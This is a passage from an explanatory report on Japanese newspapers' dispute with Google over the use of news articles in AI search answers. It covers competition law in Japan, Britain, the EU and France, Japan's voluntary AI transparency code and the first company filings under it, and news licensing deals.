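| Stay in search without snippets, which also keeps it out of AI answers | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 |
| Leave Google altogether | 0 | 640,000 | 640,000 |

This newspaper loses 120,000 visits a month to AI answers, but it would lose even more by refusing them. It would lose another 80,000 if it gave up its snippets, or another 240,000 if it left Google, even though some readers would then come to the site directly. So it stays, and Google can use its articles in AI answers without paying.

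Google could counter that it sends the newspaper 240,000 visits a month for free, as the last row of the table shows. Much of the legal argument is about whether those visits justify the terms that come with them.

### What the Japanese offence requires

MLex reported that NSK suspects Google of abusing a superior bargaining position. Under the Antimonopoly Act, a company commits this offence if it uses its superior position over a trading partner to impose certain disadvantages that are unjust in light of normal business practice. These include making the partner provide money, services or other economic benefits, and setting terms that harm the partner.

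A company's position is superior only in relation to a particular partner. Under guidelines the JFTC issued in 2010, a company holds such a position if losing its business would hurt the partner so badly that the partner would have to accept even very unfavourable demands. The JFTC considers how much the partner depends on the company, how strong the company is in its market and whether the partner could switch to another company.

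Newspapers can easily show that Google is strong and hard to replace. Showing that they depend on it is harder, because they earn so little online. The newspaper in the table would lose 27% of its remaining visits if it left Google. If its digital income fell in proportion, and it earned the average 2.48% of its revenue online, it would lose about 0.7% of its total revenue. Google could reasonably doubt that a company would accept very unfavourable terms to avoid that loss.

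NSK could reply that the JFTC should look at the website as a business in itself, or at the digital income newspapers will need as print declines. An online-only publisher would have a much simpler case.

The law also requires a trading relationship. Most newspapers have no contract with Google for crawling, but that probably isn't a serious obstacle. Under guidelines the JFTC issued in 2019, people who give a digital platform their personal data in return for a free service can count as its trading partners. A newspaper that gives Google its articles in return for a free listing is in a similar position.

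The hardest element to predict is whether the terms are unjust. When a company makes a partner supply something for free, the JFTC weighs the burden on the partner against the direct benefit to it. Google would presumably count every visit from its search engine as a benefit, which would make the terms look generous. NSK would find them poor because it would count only the visits that come through links in AI answers, since Google listed publishers' sites in search long before it offered AI answers.

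If the JFTC found an abuse, it could impose a surcharge of 1% of Google's trade with the affected partners and order Google to stop. But Google pays nothing for most of these articles, so it isn't clear what the 1% would apply to. An order to change Google's terms would probably matter more than the surcharge.

### Dominance and harm to rivals

Under European competition law, by contrast, the European Commission has to show that a company dominates a defined market and that it abused that dominance. Broadly, a company is dominant if it can act without much regard for competitors or customers. A Japanese supermarket chain can hold a superior position over a small supplier without dominating any market. The difference matters less for Google, because the Commission found it dominant in general search in 2017 and the EU's highest court upheld that decision in 2024.

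NSK's claim is mainly that Google exploits newspapers as suppliers, since they provide material for its AI answers in order to keep their place in search. The word "tie" can be misleading here because, in an ordinary tying case, a seller makes its customers take a second product with the one they want.

A separate argument is that Google's practice harms rival AI companies. OpenAI lets publishers block its search crawler by name, so it may have to negotiate for articles that Google gets through its search engine. This could give Google an advantage in AI search that is unrelated to the quality of its answers.

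The Japan Fair Trade Commission (JFTC) considered a related problem in its report on generative AI, *生成AIに関する実態調査報告書 ver.1.0* (2025). It warned that companies with a strong position in a digital service may break the Antimonopoly Act if they build their own AI models into it and this makes it hard for other AI companies to find customers. One foreign developer told the JFTC that there was no tie because its AI functions were improvements to an existing service rather than a separate product. Another company expected a rival to gain a large distribution advantage from such integration.

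The report is less useful to NSK than it may appear because it deals with AI companies that lose customers, whereas newspapers complain that they can no longer refuse the use of their articles in AI answers. The JFTC also stressed that the market was still young and that few respondents had pointed to specific harmful conduct.

### The JFTC's inquiry

The JFTC had examined news and technology platforms before AI Overviews reached Japan. For a report published in September 2023, it received questionnaire responses from 220 news companies and 2,000 consumers and interviewed 65 interested parties, according to an archived copy of its announcement.

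The clearest warning in that report was for news portals, such as Yahoo News, which republish whole articles under licence. Portals paid an average of 124 yen per 1,000 page views. The JFTC said that a portal with a superior bargaining position could break the Act by imposing extremely low fees, and that Yahoo might have such a position. Search differs because search engines usually show only a headline and a snippet and pay no licence fee. For the sector as a whole, including search, the JFTC relied on the companies to talk to each other and promised to monitor their progress.

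AI search makes that distinction less clear. It can give readers what they wanted from an article without sending them to the newspaper, as a portal can, but like a search engine it generally has no licence.

When the JFTC announced its inquiry into AI search in December 2025, its secretary general, Hiroo Iwanari, said generative AI was developing quickly, according to Digital Watch's *Japan investigates AI search services over news use*.

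The main survey began the following July. The JFTC wrote to some 370 media companies that run news websites to ask about fees and the unauthorised use of their articles, according to Jiji Press' *Japan FTC to Conduct Media Survey over AI Article Use* (2026). The JFTC also planned to question about 2,000 consumers and hold hearings with companies including Google and LY. *Japan begins survey of publishers in AI news-distribution study* (Sakamaki, 2026) reported that the JFTC was examining whether the competition concerns raised in Europe could also arise in Japan.

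If the JFTC's survey finds clear or possible violations, the commission will urge the companies concerned to make improvements, Jiji reported. The survey is not a formal case against a particular company or a finding that anyone broke the law, and the JFTC can issue an order only after a formal investigation. In April 2025, after an investigation that began in October 2023, it ordered Google to stop imposing certain conditions on Android phone makers that favoured Google's search and browser apps.

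The JFTC does not appear to have published any results from the AI search survey by early December 2026. The results may be partly out of date when they appear, because the survey began on 8 July, while Google was still gradually introducing its new control (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report & AI Control Live*). Some newspapers may have described a choice that has since changed. All the media companies in the survey belong to NSK or to the associations for magazines and commercial broadcasters, so many of them have an interest in the outcome. Their answers can show how much they depend on Google, but the JFTC will need the companies' own data to check what they say about lost traffic.

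### Britain's order

Britain has gone further than Japan, under a law that doesn't require proof of abuse. In October 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google "strategic market status" in search, a designation for companies with substantial and entrenched market power. This lets the CMA set rules for Google in advance. It imposed the first on 3 June 2026, in its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026).

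One legal purpose of the CMA's order is to prevent Google from requiring or encouraging publishers to use its generative AI services alongside its ordinary search engine. This purpose is close to NSK's complaint.

The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* is binding and requires Google to let publishers withhold their pages from training and from use in answering questions, in its search features and in other AI products such as Gemini. Google must not get around a refusal by obtaining the same pages elsewhere. It must also give publishers detailed figures on how people engage with their content in AI search, and take reasonable steps to credit sources clearly and accurately.

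Google may not punish a publisher for refusing, for example by moving its pages down in ordinary search. The order took effect on 3 December 2026, except for the duty to offer control over individual pages. It will last until October 2030 unless the CMA changes or withdraws it.

The CMA's order applies to what Google shows people in Britain, but it benefits publishers anywhere, so a Japanese newspaper can rely on it when someone in London searches Google. The CMA included foreign publishers partly because readers might otherwise move from British sites that had opted out to foreign ones that couldn't. The rule against punishing publishers isn't limited to British users, because the CMA wanted to stop Google from retaliating in other countries. But Japan's government has issued no equivalent order that a newspaper could use in a dispute about Japanese readers.

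Several publishers and trade groups wanted the CMA to make Google use separate crawlers for search and AI. This would have given newspapers a simple way to refuse AI use through robots.txt. The CMA thought separate crawlers and better settings would be about equally effective, but that crawling the web twice would cost much more. Googlebot accounted for about half of all web crawling in May 2025. The CMA also pointed out that someone would still have to check what Google did with the pages after collecting them.

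The order does not cover payment. Some respondents warned the CMA that publishers might feel unable to opt out because AI Overviews are so prominent, and would therefore gain little bargaining power. The CMA still expected the controls to help, but promised to monitor whether publishers could secure fair payment. Sarah Cardell, the CMA's chief executive, told a parliamentary committee in July that the agency was ready to work on payment if the order proved insufficient.

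The CMA also declined to require separate choices for AI Overviews and AI Mode, reasoning that more settings would make the system harder to use. Google can still use open-source datasets that contain pages a publisher has withheld, because those datasets are available to everyone. A newspaper whose articles are already in such a dataset gets less protection than the order's general terms suggest.

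A second British order, issued on 17 June, requires Google to rank ordinary results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including within AI features, according to the CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026). This might help a publisher that suspects Google of favouring sites it has payment deals with.

### The EU, France and other countries

In June 2025 the legal campaign group Foxglove and two groups representing publishers and the web asked the EU and the CMA to act before completing a full investigation. Foxglove's *Google's Interference with Freedom of Speech and Consumer Access to News* (2025) requested interim measures to stop Google from using web content in AI Overviews without offering an opt-out.

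The European Commission opened an investigation in December 2025. It is examining whether Google distorts competition by using publishers' work in AI Overviews and AI Mode without fairly compensating them or giving them a meaningful way to refuse (Cousins, 2026, *Artificial intelligence*). The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Google's new control may address the complaint about refusal, but not the one about compensation.

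The French dispute is mainly about payment. In August 2026 APIG, a federation of nearly 300 newspapers, complained to France's competition authority, according to the OECD's *French Newspapers File Complaint Against Google Over AI-Generated Summaries* (2026). APIG estimates that Google's AI features have reduced traffic to newspapers' websites by 33% to 38%. It wants Google to negotiate and pay for using newspapers' articles in these features, the Korean news site iNews24 reports.

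The French newspapers have a legal advantage over Japanese ones. A 2019 EU directive gave press publishers a right of their own over online uses of their articles, which lets them seek payment from search engines. France's competition authority fined Google 500 million euros in 2021 after negotiations went badly, and another 250 million euros in 2024 for failing to provide information needed to calculate payments. APIG can therefore argue that Google has broken earlier promises by introducing a new use of news without permission or payment, whereas NSK has no comparable agreement to enforce.

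The traffic estimate comes from the complainants and doesn't establish that AI caused the fall, which Google disputes.

Brazil's competition authority, CADE, began investigating Google's use of news in 2019 and effectively shelved the case in 2024 for lack of evidence. Cousins reports that CADE moved the case to a full investigation in April 2026 because AI summaries had changed how Google used articles. CADE has suggested that the practice could be an exploitative abuse, but the lawyer Simone Lahorgue Nunes says the case law on such abuses is less settled in Brazil than in the EU.

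In the United States, Penske Media, which publishes Rolling Stone, sued Google in September 2025. Penske claims that without its dominance in search, Google would have to pay to republish journalism or train on it. Google has asked the court to dismiss the suit as "legally defective in every way," according to LexisNexis' *Google defends AI search summaries in Rolling Stone publisher's lawsuit*.

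### Google's defence

Google told the CMA that Search is one integrated product rather than a collection of separable features. It said that AI Overviews and AI Mode increasingly work together and that users can move between them without starting again. If so, asking for ordinary search without AI is more like asking Google to remove part of a product than to offer two products separately.

But Google can combine AI answers with search for readers without making publishers accept both or neither. Its search engine now includes AI answers that leave out sites that refuse to appear in them. Google's objections to giving publishers more control have also tended to weaken. It warned the CMA that control over individual pages would require constant and expensive recrawling, then confirmed that it could provide this control within nine months. The CMA saw no evidence that more crawling would be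 necessary.

Google accused publishers of free riding. It objected to letting them refuse the use of their articles for training while still allowing those articles to appear in AI answers outside Search, because they would keep the traffic without contributing to the models that produce the answers. The objection has some merit, since the models need text to train on. But a newspaper that refuses training still supplies the facts for an answer about this morning's news, and it may get few visits in return.

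A better argument for Google is that newspapers get visits from its ordinary results for free, while other businesses pay for a place at the top. *Google v. the News* (2025), a set of slides for a conference in Copenhagen, describes the older arrangement as symbiotic. That description became harder to defend as Google put more information on its own page and sent publishers fewer readers.

A low price also doesn't prove that Google abused its power. Dozens of outlets report an election result, so even a search company with no market power could get the facts from another site if one newspaper asked for money. The bridge story is different because only one newspaper has it. If Google can use that story without paying because the newspaper can't leave search, the case for abuse is much stronger. A regulator would need more than a total for lost traffic to tell these two reasons for a low price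 apart.

Google also argues that AI Overviews make Search more helpful, though Agarwal and Sen's experiment provided little evidence for this. Letting newspapers withdraw could still make answers worse, particularly on local news, where there may be no other good source. The CMA thought readers would benefit in the long run if publishers could afford to keep producing good material. That is plausible, but the CMA acknowledged that the benefits were hard to quantify precisely.

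### Does the new control answer NSK's complaint?

Newspapers can now refuse AI answers without giving up their ordinary search listing, which answers NSK's central complaint. The JFTC could still examine the two years when newspapers lacked this choice, since changing terms later does not make a company's earlier conduct legal.

Google offers the control voluntarily in Japan, so it could change it or add conditions without breaching any order there. Nor does any order require Google to keep its promise not to lower the ranking of sites that opt out. If newspapers that leave AI answers also lose their place in Top Stories or in payment deals, the JFTC would have to decide whether they can choose freely. Newspapers are also included unless they object, while NSK has long argued that AI companies should ask permission first.

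A newspaper may gain little by opting out alone, because rivals can rewrite its stories and Google can answer from their versions. If the newspaper in the table opted out alone, Google might send it 290,000 visits a month instead of 280,000. If every outlet with the same news opted out, Google would have less to answer from, and the newspaper might get 370,000. These figures are also invented, but they illustrate why low use of the control wouldn't prove that publishers are happy with AI answers.

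NSK can't easily solve this by telling its members to opt out together. The Antimonopoly Act also limits what competitors and their trade associations can agree to do, and a collective boycott of Google's AI answers could break the law. Each newspaper therefore has to decide on its own, unless the government makes a rule for all of them or the JFTC explains how far they may cooperate.

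## What rules has the Japanese government made so far?

The Japanese government has made no binding rules for AI search services. Its main step is the Principle Code, a voluntary code on intellectual property and transparency for generative AI companies, which it adopted on 25 August 2026. Google filed a statement under the code in October, but it won't tell publishers whether particular pages are in its training data.

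### A law without fines

Japan's parliament passed the AI Act in May 2025. The Act created an AI strategy headquarters in the cabinet, requires the government to write a basic plan for AI, and makes transparency one of its basic principles. If AI harms people's rights, the government can investigate and give guidance to the companies involved, but it can't fine them. The government chose this light approach because it wants Japan to be the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI.

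Most of the detail is in guidelines. The communications and economy ministries publish general guidelines for AI businesses, which recommend, for example, that companies keep logs of how they trained their systems and what the systems produced. The Principle Code is a guideline on a narrower subject. In January 2026 the business association 新経済連盟 asked which article of the AI Act the code was based on. The final text cites no article, only the spirit of the Act, and companies are not legally required to follow the code.

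### Whom the code covers

The Cabinet Office's *Principles-Code for Protection of Intellectual Property Protection and Transparency* (provisional English translation) applies to anyone who develops generative AI and offers it to the public, or who offers the public a service built on it. It covers Google, OpenAI, Perplexity and LY, even when LY uses another company's model. It applies wherever a company is located, as long as people in Japan can use its service.

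Researchers who release nothing to the public are exempt, as are companies that build a system only from their own data and offer it only to their own customers. Nikkei's ASK! NIKKEI is probably exempt because it uses the paper's own articles to answer subscribers' questions.

Another exemption covers AI that serves a single industry and almost never reproduces anyone's creative expression. A general AI search service can't claim this exemption on the grounds that it mostly provides facts. When panel member Tamura suggested opening the exemption to general-purpose AI, officials replied that companies might exploit it to avoid the code, according to the minutes in 内閣官房's *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第13回）* (2026).

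### What companies should publish

Under Principle 1, a company publishes an outline of its AI on its website. The outline covers the company's models and how it trained them, the kinds of data it used, and the names and purposes of its crawlers, including any that other firms run for it. The regional newspaper with the bridge story could use those names to complete its robots.txt file.

The company also reports what it does to protect intellectual property, such as using crawlers that respect paywalls and robots.txt, avoiding pirate sites, trying to prevent infringing output, and giving rights holders someone to contact. Foreign companies could misread the paywall item, because the English translation seems to say that AI companies should put up their own paywalls. The Japanese draft of 18 August says clearly that their crawlers should respect other people's paywalls.

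Companies should publish their policy for each crawler and announce any change, such as the one OpenAI made with ChatGPT-User.

However, Principle 1 doesn't distinguish AI search from ordinary search. Google can truthfully report that Googlebot obeys robots.txt, even though the crawler serves both. Tamura had wanted the final text to mention this problem, but it doesn't.

### Questions from publishers and users

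Under Principle 2, rights holders who are in a legal dispute or preparing for one can ask an AI company whether its training data includes a particular web address. They have to explain why they are asking and promise to use the answer only for that purpose. The company may charge a fee or limit the number of requests, as long as this doesn't make people give up.

In the code's example, someone who finds AI output resembling their work gives the company the address of the page where they published it, and learns whether the company's crawler covered that domain. NSK wanted publishers to be able to ask about specific articles, but a footnote rules this out. The regional newspaper could therefore find out whether a company had crawled its site, but not whether it had taken the bridge story.

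NSK also wanted "preparing" for a dispute to include the stage at which a publisher is still deciding whether to sue. The final text is narrower. It requires a publisher to give the company good reason to believe that the publisher is preparing a case, which is awkward for a publisher that needs the company's answer to decide whether it has a case.

Principle 3 gives similar help to people who use AI. Suppose a bus company employee copies an AI answer about the bridge into a notice for passengers, then finds a very similar passage in the newspaper. The employee could send the AI company the question, the answer and the article's web address, and ask whether the newspaper's site was in the training data. The employee would have to promise not to use the reply in a lawsuit.

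### Comply or explain

The code's method comes from Japan's Stewardship Code for institutional investors. A company either follows each principle or publishes its reason for not doing so. It then files a form with the Cabinet Office's intellectual property secretariat, which adds the company to a public list with a link to its statement. Companies should normally review their statements every year.

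A company need not reveal trade secrets or information about safety and security. Giving grounds for saying that a particular disclosure is technically impossible counts as an explanation. The company can't simply point to a clause in its terms of service, and if it has no system for answering requests yet, it should say when it will have one. According to the Cabinet Secretariat's minutes, a panel member who spoke for start-ups asked in August whether a small company could cite cost as a reason, and officials said cost alone would be hard to accept.

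But nobody in government judges the explanations. According to the filing form, the secretariat checks only that a company is really in business and has posted its statement at the address given. It doesn't compare the statement with the code or answer questions from third parties. The code also discourages criticising a company straight away just because it has left something out. A poor explanation therefore has little effect on a company unless publishers and customers read it and object.

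### The arguments over the draft

The public consultation ran from 26 December 2025 to 26 January 2026 and drew 2,161 comments, 99 of them from companies and other organisations. These totals include repeat submissions, so they don't reliably show the balance of opinion. According to the government's summary, some people wanted binding rules, or legislation if enough companies ignored the code. One commenter proposed keeping an AI service off the market until its explanation was good enough. Others objected that a public list of companies would make the code compulsory in practice.

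At the hearings on 21 and 23 April, news organisations supported the code but doubted that it would work without enforcement. The commercial broadcasters pointed out that it had no legal force and that no one would check compliance, according to 内閣官房's *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第12回）* (2026). They still wanted the government to start with it and improve it later. They also asked for a rule against using sites for training or retrieval if those sites had refused. The final code sets a weaker standard, that companies should work towards crawlers that obey refusals.

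The record industry worried that if each company decides for itself what counts as a trade secret, it can withhold almost anything and outsiders can't check the claim. The final text only partly addresses this, by asking companies to consider a request seriously and discuss it before refusing on those grounds.

The BSA, a software trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, made the strongest case against the draft. It argued that companies would feel forced to comply because the government would publish who had accepted the code and might link it to public programmes. It also objected to public disclosure. It said that European rules direct much of this information to regulators and to businesses that build on a model, and that details of how a company trains its models could help attackers and competitors. The BSA wanted the government to delete Principles 2 and 3, saying that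 they would be expensive to follow and would encourage abusive lawsuits.

The Japan Intellectual Property Association, which has members on both sides, had a more mixed position. It accepted the need for transparency but wanted the government to begin with Principle 1, for developers only. It feared that companies would publish very little if they were unsure what counted as a trade secret. It also thought "comply or explain" could turn into pressure simply to comply.

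These objections carry some weight, but the two groups were vague when panel members pressed them. Most of the sample disclosures the panel had were not very revealing. In the samples for the consultation, a company describes its model's design only as a "Transformer architecture", which is true of most language models. Okada and Okumura each asked the Intellectual Property Association which items would give away secrets at that level of detail. The association mentioned architecture and design specifications, but its members hadn't agreed on a list, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's April minutes.

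Some commenters argued that even crawler names were sensitive, because website owners could use them to work out which company was collecting what. Another panel member, Ueno, noted that search companies already publish the names of many of their crawlers, and asked whether this had caused them the same problem. The BSA said it was still checking with its members what they could disclose. The objection to naming crawlers is particularly weak for AI search, because the service usually links to the pages it has used.

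NSK replied to the objection about cost that requests would be expensive for publishers too, so they would have little reason to make frivolous ones. That is reasonable for newspapers, but less so for the general public, who can also make requests under Principle 3. A group of 11 AI start-ups raised the more practical difficulty that small companies, which often have no trained legal staff, would have to decide whether the person making a request really held the rights.

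### How the final text differs

The government made most of its changes in the draft it showed the panel on 18 August. It added the exemptions for closed and industry-specific systems, and wrote that the code was not legally binding. It extended the protection for trade secrets to safety and security information, and accepted technical impossibility as an explanation. It also removed a comparison with the EU's AI Act, which an earlier draft had named as one of the models for the code. The final text also contains no link to government programmes.

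Most of these changes favour AI companies. A panel member speaking for AI businesses said the new version would be easier to follow. The BSA welcomed the narrower scope on 20 August but still wanted Principles 2 and 3 removed. It noted that a California bill on disclosing training material had just failed, and urged Japan not to rush. The government published the code five days later and kept both principles.

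Publishers also benefited when the government dropped an exception in the draft. The exception had let companies that used open-source software meet some of the requirements by pointing to the software's licence, and both rights holders and businesses had questioned it.

The government also partly met NSK's request on knowledge data, the stored documents that AI services use to answer questions. In April, NSK had asked the government to make clear that companies should disclose these documents, and the Intellectual Property Association had asked whether the draft covered retrieval. Principle 1 now expressly includes the types of data used in retrieval-augmented generation.

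An outline of data types doesn't identify anyone's articles, though. An AI search company could satisfy this part of the code by writing that it retrieves "publicly available news pages", and the regional newspaper still wouldn't know whether the company had stored its bridge story.

The newspaper may not be able to find out by asking, either. In the August draft, Principles 2 and 3 cover data used for training, validation "and so on" (等), but don't mention retrieval. A publisher could argue that "and so on" includes knowledge data, but a company could dispute this. The English translation adds to the confusion because it includes "other purposes" in Principle 3 but not in Principle 2. The principles therefore give NSK the general disclosure it requested, but probably not the individual answers that would help a newspaper prove its case.

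### The first filings

The secretariat began accepting filings on 26 October. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *生成AIの知財コード、届け出初日は5社 Googleは学習データの個別照会を実施せず* that five companies filed that day: Google, ABEJA, SB Intuitions, Truth-Science and By My Side Labs. Microsoft, OpenAI, Perplexity and LY were not on the list of 27 October. The secretariat warned that listings could take time, so their absence from that list doesn't prove that they refused.

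Google's statement covers the generative AI models and services it offers the public in Japan. It provides the information for Principle 1, including a list of crawlers. It also points website owners to Google-Extended, a setting for controlling the use of their content, but this setting doesn't cover AI Overviews or AI Mode.

Google declined to follow Principles 2 and 3. It said disclosure by web address did not reflect "current technical reality", because a model doesn't store its training data or the addresses it came from. It also said it had no reliable way to tell outsiders whether it had trained on a particular address, and that answering might expose trade secrets or security information.

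Google's main reason accurately describes a trained model, but Principle 2 concerns what a company collected, and the company might have kept a record of that outside the model. The reason is even weaker for AI search, as it was when the BSA gave it, because Google could hardly say it had no way of knowing whether its index contained the newspaper's bridge story.

ABEJA, a Japanese AI company, also declined to answer individual questions. It said it didn't have the addresses its training data came from, and invited people to search the part of the data it had published. At the April hearing, its representative had explained why a developer can lack these addresses. A developer typically gives a crawler only a site's front page, and the crawler follows links from there. The crawler's logs might show which pages it collected, but common crawlers don't automatically record this information in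 a usable form.

SB Intuitions, a SoftBank group company, agreed to follow both principles for its Sarashina3 models and other products. It will check its training data and its sources as far as its records allow and within limits it considers reasonable. It has published a policy for handling requests and set up an online form.

SB Intuitions' promise weakens the claim that such answers are impossible, at least for a developer that keeps adequate records. It doesn't show that Google could do the same at its much larger scale. The promise is also untested, and "reasonable" could mean very little.

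In April the panel member Fukui worried that big foreign companies would accept the code and then give explanations instead of complying. Google's filing fits that prediction for the two principles that matter most in a dispute. But ABEJA made the same choice, so companies did not simply split into Japanese and foreign camps. The pressure to comply also seems to have been weaker than the BSA feared, since two of the best-known companies on the list declined.

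### Will legislation follow?

The government has left open the possibility of legislation. In August, Okada again doubted that companies would volunteer information to people who might sue them. Officials replied that some AI companies in foreign lawsuits had disclosed data without a court forcing them to. They also said the government would have to consider legislation if the code proved insufficient, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's minutes. They gave no deadline and didn't say how they would measure success.

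Fukui suggested combining the code with a small change in the law, which he thought could make the code far more effective. One possibility is to make only the crawler disclosures compulsory. That would involve few trade secrets and give newspapers information they could use immediately, though it wouldn't require companies to obey a refusal.

The government's intellectual property plan for 2026 goes beyond the code in some respects. Sekiguchi (2026) reported in *Japan’s 2026 IP plan moves AI copyright, piracy battles into growth strategy* that the plan sets up work on stronger civil remedies and collective enforcement of rights. Collective enforcement could help regional newspapers that can't afford to sue on their own. Stronger remedies would help a newspaper only if an AI service had copied its wording, not just the facts it reported.

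The code does not change copyright law. The BSA wanted the code to confirm that the Agency for Cultural Affairs had not changed its interpretation of the exception for computer analysis. The final text doesn't discuss the exception, so the copyright council's 2024 document remains the main official guidance on it. Giving publishers' refusals more force under the exception would require amending the Copyright Act.

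### The demands of 20 April

Of NSK's requests, the government has fully met only the one to finish the code quickly. Newspapers also got a way to opt out of Google's AI answers, as they had asked, but the Japanese government did not provide it.

| What NSK asked for | What the government had done by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A legal duty for AI companies to respect refusals | Created no such duty. The code asks companies to report whether their crawlers follow robots.txt. |
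| An opt-out from Google's AI search that keeps ordinary listing | Made no rule. Google has offered the choice in Japan voluntarily since 31 August. |
| Early completion of the Principle Code | Published it on 25 August, four months after the statement, and took filings from 26 October. |
| A stronger Principle Code | Added retrieval data and dropped the open-source exception, but widened the exemptions and left the code non-binding. |
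| More openness about how AI search uses content | Asked for crawler names and types of retrieval data. Publishers have no clear way to ask about stored articles. |
| Attention to Google's possible breach of the Antimonopoly Act | The JFTC continued the inquiry it had announced before the statement, and has published no finding. |

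## Can licensing and payment deals settle the dispute?

Licensing deals can settle the dispute for publishers that are offered good terms, and several AI companies now pay for news. But such deals are unlikely to settle it for most Japanese newspapers as long as AI search services can use articles without one.

Publishers disagree about whether to license their articles at all. *米ニューズデイとシアトル・タイムズがOpenAIとマイクロソフトを提訴、著作権侵害を主張* (久遠, 2026) reports that two American papers, Newsday and the Seattle Times, have sued OpenAI and Microsoft and want the companies to destroy their datasets and models. Others, including the Washington Post, have signed contracts instead. The Yomiuri and the Asahi license articles to one AI service while suing Perplexity over another.

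### What a licence has to settle

If an AI search service offers to license articles from the regional newspaper that has the bridge story, the two sides have to agree which articles the licence covers. The newspaper might license its archive but hold back each morning's exclusives for a day. It can't license agency reports or freelance photographs that belong to someone else.

They also have to agree on how the articles will be used. A licence for AI answers is much easier to end than one for training, because the service can delete the articles from its index, but a developer can't easily remove their influence from a finished model. The contract should also say how much of an article an answer may reproduce, because a licence that allows four-paragraph paraphrases will reduce visits to the newspaper's site more than one that allows a sentence and a link.

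Measuring how much the service uses a newspaper's work is harder. The service might retrieve the newspaper's story, a rival's rewrite and the prefecture's notice, then cite only the notice. The newspaper would then be paid only if the contract counts retrievals rather than citations. A third method, estimating how much each source influenced the answer, is fairer in principle, but it depends on a formula that the service runs on its own records, so the newspaper would need a right to audit those records.

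A fixed annual fee is predictable, but it doesn't rise if AI answers replace more visits. The alternative is to share revenue according to use. In a hypothetical example, a service charges 980 yen a month, sets aside half for publishers, and answers 100 questions a month for each subscriber, which leaves publishers 4.9 yen per answer. If the bridge story accounts for 60% of an answer, the newspaper gets 2.9 yen. Twenty thousand such answers would bring in about 59,000 yen, less than two weeks of a reporter's pay.

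Payment by use also rewards whatever people ask about most. A baseball result could easily earn more than the engineers' findings, even though it cost almost nothing to report.

### Why a service has little reason to pay

If a company can crawl a story without a licence, or take the facts from another outlet's version, a licence is worth little more than the legal trouble it avoids. Companies do have other reasons to buy one, such as access to subscriber-only articles, archives that were never online, or a feed that delivers stories faster than a crawler can find them. This may be why Kyodo, a news agency, reached an agreement with Google while NSK says that contracts generally fail.

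A newspaper bargaining alone is weak for a second reason. The invented regional paper, for example, loses 120,000 of its million monthly visits to Google's AI answers. If a million visits a month would earn it 496 million yen a year, each visit is worth about 41 yen.

| | Visits a month | Value a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lost to AI answers | 120,000 | 60 million yen |
| Recovered if the paper opts out alone | 10,000 | 5 million yen |
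| Recovered if every outlet with the same news opts out | 90,000 | 45 million yen |

If Google offered this newspaper 6 million yen a year to stay in its AI answers, the newspaper would do better to accept, even though the answers cost it ten times as much, because it would lose most of the same visits if it refused. If all the outlets could act together, each would have reason to hold out for more than 45 million yen, but competition law limits how far they may act together.

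Deals and rules are only partly alternatives. A legal duty to respect refusals would not set a price, but it would leave an AI company worse off without a licence, giving it more reason to pay for one.

### Licensed AI services in Japan

*AIに記事を｢タダ乗り｣させない､KDDIとソフトバンクが始めた出版社･新聞社へ対価を戻す新たな仕組み* (石井, August 2026) presents services from the telecoms companies KDDI and SoftBank as new ways to return money to publishers and newspapers. So far, neither does much to address NSK's complaint.

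KDDI launched its service, Buffmee, on 28 July. It answers questions using about 150 books, magazines and specialist websites whose publishers have given permission, and it cites its sources, according to Telecompaper's *KDDI launches AI service based on licensed publishing and media content*. It doesn't search the wider internet. Much of the material is educational or about subjects such as cooking and parenting, so a commuter who asked about the bridge would probably get nothing useful.

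Compare the Cloud's *KDDI's Buffmee bets on vetted sources over broad retrieval* reports that users get up to 100 free conversations a day, or unlimited use for 980 yen a month, a fee KDDI is waiving for the first year. If publishers' income depended on subscriptions, they would earn almost nothing in that year, so KDDI is presumably paying them some other way or asking them to wait. Natasha Rybak, an analyst at GlobalData, sees the benefit to publishers as "a controlled route to surface licensed material", which is useful but does not in itself provide income.

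Through its data marketplace, GaranAI, SoftBank holds material from newspapers and entertainment companies and supplies it to AI developers. It opened a trial version on 22 July, with Kyodo and the Sankei among the suppliers, and hopes to launch fully in or after January 2027, according to ケータイ Watch's *ソフトバンクがAI学習向けデータ基盤「GaranAI」のベータ版を提供開始、共同通信や産経新聞などがデータ提供* (2026). GaranAI may give newspapers a new market for their archives, and under the government's 2024 copyright guidance, evidence of such a market could strengthen their objections to unlicensed training. But the headline describes GaranAI as a platform for AI training, and it isn't clear that it also pays newspapers when AI answers use current news.

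ELNET AI, a less well-known service, comes closer to what newspapers want. ELNET, a press-clipping company, and NTT Docomo Business launched it on 1 October, after a pilot that began in April. It answers business customers' questions using newspaper articles from the past ten years, including that morning's. According to ELNET・NTTドコモビジネス's *ELNETとNTTドコモビジネス、新聞記事を活用した生成AIサービス「ELNET AI」を正式リリース* (2026), 47 newspapers and one news agency, Jiji, have licensed their articles. The named papers include the Asahi, Yomiuri, Mainichi and Sankei, 15 regional papers and 21 trade papers.

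ELNET AI estimates how much each article influenced an answer and shares revenue accordingly. The companies have applied for a patent on the method. Customers can open the original article beside the answer. The full version also draws on public web pages from government offices and companies. If an answer took the eight months from the prefecture's notice, the newspaper's share might shrink, even if the prefecture acted only because of the newspaper's reporting.

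ELNET AI is good evidence that a company can license dozens of Japanese newspapers at once, including small ones, and pay them according to use. It is weaker evidence that Google or Perplexity could do the same. ELNET had already spent 40 years obtaining permission for its clippings, and the Asahi and the Yomiuri are among its shareholders. Its customers are companies that already pay for a clipping service, a much smaller market than the public, and ELNET AI has been running for only two months.

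A platform can also pay people who have no bargaining power. The Japanese site note, where anyone can publish, announced on 18 November that it would pay writers according to how often AI systems consult their posts when writing answers. According to AdverTimes' *AIによる記事の「タダ乗り」に一石か noteが “参照” 実績に応じた報酬還元へ 一般投稿者も対象、AI学習拒否でも受け取り可能* (2026), ordinary users qualify, even if they refuse to let AI train on their posts. The site therefore treats using posts for training and using them for answers as separate uses.

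### Google's payments and their conditions

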